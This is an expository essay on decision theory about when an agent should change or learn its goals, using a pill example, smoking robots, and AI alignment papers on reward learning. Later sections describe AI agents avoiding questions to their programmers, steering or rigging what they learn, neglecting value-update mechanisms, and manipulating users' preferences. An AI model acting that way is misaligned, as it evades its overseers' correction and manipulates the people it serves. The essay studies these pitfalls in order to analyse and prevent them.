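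Changing your goals, if you can, will sometimes help when changing only your decision rule would not. Your mother will buy you lunch only if you dislike meat. If you adopted a rule of never eating it but still longed for a steak, you would have to buy your own lunch. Likewise, in the scanning case, an agent who followed a rule of leaving the thousand dollars but had no aversion to taking it would probably find the opaque box empty.

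People may also judge whether someone is trustworthy by her unguarded remarks, which depend on what she cares about. Adopting a rule of keeping agreements wouldn't change those remarks. She could also adopt a rule of talking like an honest person, but keeping up the act would be exhausting. If she came to value honesty, she would talk differently and also keep her agreements.

Threats are another example. Gauthier observes that carrying out a failed threat normally leaves one worse off than if one had never made it. By his test, carrying it out is therefore irrational, so an agent who deliberates as he recommends can't sincerely make the threat. An agent that comes to value revenge can, which is why Omohundro includes valuing revenge among his exceptions.

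If a predictor cares only about what an agent will do, and can work that out from her decision rule, the agent needs to change only the rule, not her goals. This may also be the better option, because she will go on pursuing her present goals in all her other decisions. If she instead gave herself an aversion to taking $1,000 from a box, she might turn down money elsewhere.

Neither change will help if the agent's goals are only a symptom of whatever causes the outcome. If Susan got rid of her desire to smoke, she would still have the condition that caused it, and would be just as likely to get cancer.

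In the smoking robots case, whether a robot has reason to change its goals depends on timing. Suppose a robot knows that it is a smoke-lover and can make itself stop caring about smoking. If the hunter hasn't yet listed the robots to destroy, the change will save it. By its present values, it will then score 0 for abstaining and surviving, instead of −90 for smoking and being destroyed. If it is already on the list, the hunter will destroy it either way, and changing would lower its score from −90 to −100 because it would no longer smoke.

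## How should an agent decide about changing its goals when it is unsure what they are?

An agent that is unsure of its goals should judge a change to them by the values it may have now, giving each possibility as much weight as the evidence supports. New evidence can shift those weights before the agent chooses, but changing its goals can't affect what it valued beforehand.

The robot that considered giving up its love of smoking knew that it was a smoke-lover. It could therefore apply the present-values test, under which an agent should change its goals only if the change would have better effects, judged by its current goals. Ruth can't apply the test so easily, because she doesn't know whether she values solitude.

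Changing one's goals can mean any of three things. Ruth might discover a value, for example if the invitations she had declined convinced her that she had valued solitude all along. She might correct a mistaken description of her values, for example by telling a letting agent that she wants a quiet street and not a lively one. Or she might replace a value, as her friend's training would do. Discovery changes her credences, correction changes a record that someone will act on, and replacement changes her utility function.

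Ruth could make two mistakes if she confuses changing her values with learning what they are. First, she might take her enjoyment of parties after the training as evidence that she had cared about company all along, though she would enjoy them whatever she had valued before. Second, she might avoid learning that she values solitude for fear of losing a love of company, though if she does value solitude, she has no such love to lose.

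### A pill that leaves Ruth wanting only company

Suppose Ruth's friend offers her a pill that will permanently leave her wanting only company. If she now values solitude, taking the pill is worth −10, because she will stop pursuing something she cares about. If she now values company, it is worth +4, because it will rid her of stray desires that get in the way, such as wanting to stay in on wet evenings. Refusing is worth 0 in either case. If p is her credence that she now values solitude, then under CDT

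U(pill) = −10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 14p

At p = 0.5 the pill scores −3, so she should refuse it.

The formula averages over the values she might have, so it needs a common scale for them, which the example assumes. If the +4 should be +12, the pill would score +1 at the same credence and she should take it.

Ruth must not set p to 0 on the grounds that the pill will make her love company, because p concerns only what she values now. Otherwise every such pill would score +4, no matter what it destroyed.

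Suppose she notices she is drawn to the pill. She thinks she would feel this way with probability 0.6 if she valued company and 0.4 if she valued solitude, since a lonely evening can make anyone wish to be more sociable. Her credence that she values solitude falls to 0.4, and the pill scores 4 − 5.6 = −1.6, so under CDT she should still refuse it.

Ruth should accept the pill once p is below 2/7, or about 0.29. One more independent sign as strong as the first would lower p only to 0.31, but a second would lower it to 0.23, where the pill scores +0.8. So under CDT, Ruth can be persuaded to replace her values because of evidence about what they already are.

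EDT also counts the evidence that taking the pill would provide. Suppose Ruth thinks she is 25% likely to take it, and that her credence that she values solitude would be 0.1 if she took it and 0.5 if she didn't. Weighted by how likely she is to take it, these average to her present 0.4. Under EDT the pill scores 4 − 1.4 = +2.6, so she should take it.

This comparison assumes that the two sets of values have a common zero as well as a common unit, and CDT doesn't need the common zero. Suppose we add 10 to the value of every outcome for a lover of solitude, so that refusing is worth 10 to her and the pill is worth 0. Under CDT both options gain 4, and the pill is still worse by 1.6. Under EDT the pill gains only 1, which takes it to 3.6, while refusing gains 5, because Ruth is more likely to value solitude if she refuses. EDT now recommends refusing. It is even harder to see what would fix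 the common zero than what would fix the common unit.

The figure of 0.1 may not apply to Ruth anyway. It could be accurate for people who take such pills on impulse, since people who love company would have the impulse more often. But if Ruth decides by averaging, she will learn nothing new about her values from her choice, as with the robots, and the pill will also score −1.6 under EDT.

### What ratifiability and self-confidence add

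With the original figures, both of Ruth's options are ratifiable, so ratifiability rules out neither. If she supposes that she has decided to take the pill, her credence that she values solitude is 0.1, and taking it is better by 2.6. If she supposes that she has decided to refuse, her credence is 0.5, and refusing is better by 3. Feeling comfortable with her decision is therefore no sign that it is correct, because she would feel comfortable with the opposite decision too.

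The self-confident rule, which uses credences conditional on the agent's actual utilities, gives a definite answer without needing a common scale. Ruth should refuse the pill if she actually values solitude, since it then scores −10, and take it if she values company, since it then scores +4. Because the pill's score under each of her possible utility functions is the same in every state, ordinary CDT gives the same result if she scores outcomes by her actual values instead of averaging, and it doesn't need a common scale either.

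By Ruth's credences, following this advice would be worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, compared with 0 for refusing. But if she does value company, she will take the pill while thinking there is a 40% chance that it will destroy what she most cares about. It is also doubtful, as with Susan's cigarettes, that a person's real desires would guide her so exactly without her noticing. If something else led her to take the pill, she would never discover her mistake, because she would no longer have the wish it had frustrated.

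### Finding out first

Ruth could get the same 2.4 by learning what she values before she decides. She has a 60% chance of learning that she values company, in which case she would take the pill and gain 4. Otherwise she would refuse it and lose nothing. Since refusing now is worth 0, she should be willing to give up as much as 2.4 to find out.

The answer would be worth most, 20/7 or about 2.9, if Ruth's credence were 2/7, where she is indifferent about the pill. At a credence of 0.2 she would take the pill for an expected gain of 1.2, but knowing the answer first would raise that to 3.2. So even when CDT recommends the pill, she has reason to find out first if she can do so easily.

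An imperfect test is worth less. Suppose Ruth's credence is 0.4 and she can try a month of busy social life, which will go well with probability 0.8 if she values company and 0.2 if she values solitude. If she takes the pill only after a good month, her expected gain is

0.6 × 0.8 × 4 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.12

If those probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, the trial would be worth nothing, because a good month would lower her credence that she values solitude to only 0.31, which isn't low enough to justify the pill.

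The trial might also change the values it is supposed to measure. A month of parties could give some lovers of solitude a taste for company. Suppose this raises their chance of a good month from 0.2 to 0.5. After a good month, Ruth's credence that she valued solitude at the start would then be 0.29, just above 2/7, so by the values she started with she should still refuse the pill. She would do better to look at existing evidence, such as how she felt after the evenings she spent alone last year.

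### When looking for evidence is itself a symptom

Good's theorem, on which these calculations rely, assumes that the act of looking for evidence is not itself evidence about the states. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023), in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, considers what happens when it is. In one example, from Patrick Maher, a psychologist called Finkelstein has put one coin in a black box and another in a white box. You may bet that the coin in the black box is heads up, and before deciding you may look in the white box for free. But Finkelstein has predicted whether you will look, and if he expected you to, he left the coin in the black box heads up. Looking is therefore evidence about that coin, although it has no effect on it.

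Ruth could be in a similar position. Suppose a counsellor offers her a free test of her values that is right 75% of the time. People who value solitude tend to avoid counsellors, so her credence that she values it would be 0.1 if she asked for the test and 0.5 if she didn't. As before, she thinks she is 25% likely to ask, so her present credence is 0.4. Suppose also, for simplicity, that taking the pill would tell her nothing more about her values.

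If she asks, her credence will be about 0.04 after a result of "company" and 0.25 after a result of "solitude". Both are below 2/7, so she will take the pill whatever the test says. If she doesn't ask, she will refuse the pill. Under CDT she compares these options using her present credence of 0.4, which gives asking a score of −1.6 and not asking a score of 0, so she should turn down the free test. If asking weren't a symptom of her values, the test would have been worth 0.8.

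Principled ratificationism is a version of CDT that adds one restriction, that an agent may never choose an act that isn't ratifiable. If Ruth supposes that she has asked for the test, her credence is 0.1. Asking and then taking the pill scores 2.6, and not asking scores 0, so asking is ratifiable. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz proves that seeking free evidence always is, provided that the agent trusts the credences she will form from it and her later acts give her no further evidence. The proof is in effect Good's theorem, applied after the agent has supposed that she will look. (The paper also assumes that not looking is no evidence about the states. That can't be true if looking is evidence and the agent might do either, since the two credences have to average to her present one. But the proof that looking is ratifiable doesn't need the assumption.)

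Ratificationism doesn't always require an agent to seek evidence about its goals. If Ruth supposes that she hasn't asked, her credence is 0.5, and asking and then taking the pill would score −3, so not asking is ratifiable too. If the test were right 90% of the time, she would follow its result, and asking would score +1.3 even on the supposition that she hadn't asked, so asking would be her only permissible choice.

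With the weaker test, Ruth seems to gain nothing from being allowed to ask. She would ignore the result, so all the useful evidence comes from her willingness to make an appointment. She can get that evidence without going, by noticing whether she wants to go. If this lowers her credence to 0.1, ordinary CDT recommends the pill and permits the test. Another drawback of principled ratificationism is that it forbids both pressing the button and refraining in a case like Paul's, where neither is ratifiable.

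### Writing down one's goals for a successor

An agent that builds a successor has to pass on its goals, and if it writes them down, what it writes may be evidence of what they are. Demski raised this difficulty when a commenter on *Smoking Lesion Steelman* proposed that the smoking robots build successors that follow CDT and consult their builders' real utility functions. Given the earlier payoffs, the two kinds of robot would disagree about the plan.

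The successor will smoke if its builder is a smoke-lover and abstain if it isn't. At even odds, a smoke-lover gives this arrangement a score of

0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 0 = −45

which is better than the −50 it expects from a successor that always abstains. A non-smoke-lover gives it a score of

0.5 × (−101) + 0.5 × 0 = −50.5

which is slightly worse than −50, so it would rather write a function that places no value on smoking.

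But if only non-smoke-lovers did this, writing such a function would prove that the hunter would spare the robot. Smoke-lovers using EDT would then want to write one too, because doing so would be good news, and their successors would miss out on the pleasure of smoking. Demski also considered letting the successor switch between the real function and a handwritten one, but suspected that any useful switching policy would again reveal too much about the robot's motives. The commenter came to agree, and added that a robot that doesn't commit permanently can't trust its future self.

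A robot that already follows CDT doesn't have this problem. If it is a smoke-lover and has to write its successor's function by hand, it scores a successor that smokes at −40 and one that abstains at −50, so it writes that smoking is good, even though it couldn't have said beforehand that it thought so. It can then discover that it is a smoke-lover by reading what it wrote. CDT treats this as a drawback only if it has bad effects, for example if the hunter reads the description and uses it to draw up the list.

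Ruth might learn about her values in the same way by writing instructions for a friend who will plan her weekends. If she finds she has filled the instructions with long walks alone, that is evidence that she values solitude. She can correct the instructions afterwards, but she couldn't correct her choice after taking the pill.

### Steering what one will learn

So far Ruth has treated a test as evidence about values she already has. An agent designed to learn its values from other people may treat the answers it gets differently. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes how such an agent might avoid asking a question, or try to influence the answer, because of what it currently values.

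In Armstrong's example, an agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two possible goals, baking cakes and killing people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask its programmers which goal is right, and their answer will settle the matter. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, for an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

In the naive version of the problem, the agent uses its current uncertainty to judge what it will do after it gets an answer. If the programmers say "cake", it will bake one, which it scores at 0.5. If they say "death", it will cause three deaths, which it scores at 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average, less than the 1.5 from causing three deaths without asking, so the agent prefers not to ask. Its mistake is to keep giving both values equal weight in cases where it has learned which is correct. If it scored a cake at 1 when cake is correct,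 and three deaths at 3 when death is correct, asking would be worth 2.

Correcting this mistake isn't enough if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it has worked out that the programmers will say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly divided and it can still score 1.5 by causing three deaths, so it prefers not to ask. If it could instead make three cakes or only one death, it would be eager to ask, and would give up some utility to make sure it heard "cake".

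The remedy is for the agent to have the credences now that it expects to have after asking. For any utility function u, let C(u) be the claim that u is the correct one. Armstrong's first condition is that for every act a,

expected P(C(u)) after doing a = P(C(u)) now

He calls this the conservation of expected ethics. The agent can expect to learn a lot from an act, but it can't expect the act to move its credence in a particular direction. If it knows that the programmers will say "cake", it must already be certain that cake is right.

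An agent can satisfy this condition and still prefer not to learn what its goals are. Suppose it can make three of one thing or only one of the other, and will find out which is easier to make before it acts. With no other information, it will make three of the easy thing and score 1.5 on average. Now a reliable source offers to tell it that the right option is the hard one. If it listened, it would make one of the hard thing and score 1, so it would rather not listen. Yet its credence in cake should average 0.5 whether it listens or not, so it satisfies the condition.

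Armstrong closes the loophole by requiring the equation to hold given any fact. If deaths are easy to cause, listening would reduce the probability that death is right to 0, so the probability given that fact must already be 0. The agent then gains nothing by refusing to listen. Armstrong admits that he doesn't know how to build an agent that meets this requirement, and that the requirement may be too strong to be useful.

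His alternative is an agent that doesn't mind having its values replaced. Suppose it now maximises u, and its designers may send a signal that makes it maximise v. When the signal arrives, its utility becomes

v − (expected v if the change happens) + (expected u if the change fails)

On average the two v terms cancel, which leaves the agent with what it would have expected without the change. It therefore pursues u until the signal comes and v afterwards, and has no reason to encourage or prevent the signal. If Ruth knew that she valued solitude, this method would add 10 to the pill's score of −10.

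Such an agent has the defects of someone who doesn't care about her future self. Armstrong points out that it would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain by its present values. He also reports the objection that it might not maintain the mechanism that updates its values, and might build other agents without it.

### Conditions on a learning process

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give a more general account of steering in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. Their agents learn a reward function, which scores a complete history of actions and observations. In their main example, a child wants to know whether to become a banker or a doctor and will accept the answer of the first parent it asks. Banking is the easier way to earn reward, since success earns 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor. Whether the child can steer what it learns depends on what it believes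 about its parents.

| What the child believes | What asking does | Type of learning process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely to be their answer | Reveals a settled fact | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Decides which parent's answer counts, without favouring a career | Unriggable but influenceable |
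| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Lets the child pick its own career | Riggable |

In an uninfluenceable process, the correct reward function depends only on the environment, and the agent's observations are evidence about that function. In an unriggable process, the agent's actions cannot change the reward function it expects to end up with, averaged over all the possibilities. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process may be influenceable.

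A riggable process can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1, whichever career is right. The child will still ask her, because it then becomes a banker and gets 10 − 1 = 9, whereas asking the father would give it only 1. But asking the father would have scored higher on both the banker's reward function and the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can lead to such a certain loss if its reward functions are suitably relabelled, and that an unriggable process never does.

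An unriggable process can still allow some manipulation. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether an agent plays white or black in a chess game. Its goal will normally be to win, but before the toss it can choose to want the other side to win instead. White's victory has a 50% chance of becoming its goal whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. The agent will swap, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one. Armstrong's 2015 condition does rule this out, because it has to hold given each result of the toss. If the toss gives the agent white, swapping changes the probability that it will want white to win from 1 to 0.

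The 2020 paper also reports simulations in which an agent moves around a small grid containing the two parents, some money and a stethoscope. Each step lowers the score by 0.1. The standard agent accepts the first answer it gets, while a comparison agent treats the mother's answer as correct even if it never asks her. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the comparison agent went straight to the money and scored 9.9, while the standard agent took a detour to ask her and scored 9.5. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the standard agent avoided them and went for the money, because it could still give banking half the weight as long as it hadn't asked. It gave itself a score of 4.9, but its score under the correct reward function was −0.1, compared with 0.9 for the comparison agent.

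The comparison agent illustrates a general way to make a learning process uninfluenceable, which is to define the correct goal by what would have happened if the agent had followed some fixed policy. Armstrong and colleagues use the example of an envelope. An agent that must maximise whatever reward function is in the envelope in an hour's time can write one itself. If it must instead maximise the function someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, writing its own gives it no evidence about what that function is. Ruth could similarly ask what she would have said about solitude if her friend had never mentioned the pill.

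This protects the learning process from the agent, but doesn't guarantee that the process identifies the right goal. In the simulations, the mother is right only because the experimenters decided she was. The paper also proves that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, defined over a larger set of possible environments, that leads to the same optimal behaviour. So some uninfluenceable process also leads the chess agent to swap its goals and lose on purpose. The reward functions in such a process can be bizarre. In the child's case, one of them is one and a half times the banker's function minus half the doctor's.

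Preventing an agent from steering its learning process also conflicts with letting people correct that process. Armstrong and colleagues think that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable, since the agent can influence the people. To avoid this, designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and what counts as a parent.

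Under CDT, Ruth's learning is uninfluenceable as long as she treats her present values as a settled fact. Suppose she knows a counsellor who tells everyone that they value company. Seeing him would leave her credence that she values solitude at 0.4, so the pill would still score −1.6. She could influence the result only if his saying that she valued company made it true. A constructivist may think this sometimes happens, because a person who has never had to choose between solitude and company may form a preference only when someone asks. In that case the question partly creates her values, so her answer is not simply a discovery.

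### Values that someone else can change

Steering is also a problem when one agent acts on behalf of another. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider AI systems that can change what their users want. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so the first one a system shows him scores −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that scores +100. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step and plans for more than two steps, its highest-scoring policy is to show him conspiracy theories at every step. Ruth's friend would reason in the same way if she gave Ruth the pill because Ruth would be glad of it afterwards.

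The system could instead score every step by Bob's initial preferences, much as the present-values test would. It would then leave him alone if he started with no interest in conspiracy theories. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist at the start, it would keep showing them to him, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences should count. They find that each either encourages influence the person might not want or is so cautious that the system should do nothing in many situations.

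Ruth is choosing for herself, so CDT evaluates her options by the values she has when she chooses. If an acquaintance talked her into valuing solitude last month, she should still score the pill at −10, just as she would if she had valued solitude all her life. She might also want to form her values without pressure. That wish would be one of her present values too, and it could give her a reason to undo what her acquaintance did. It would also count against letting a pill determine what she wants next.
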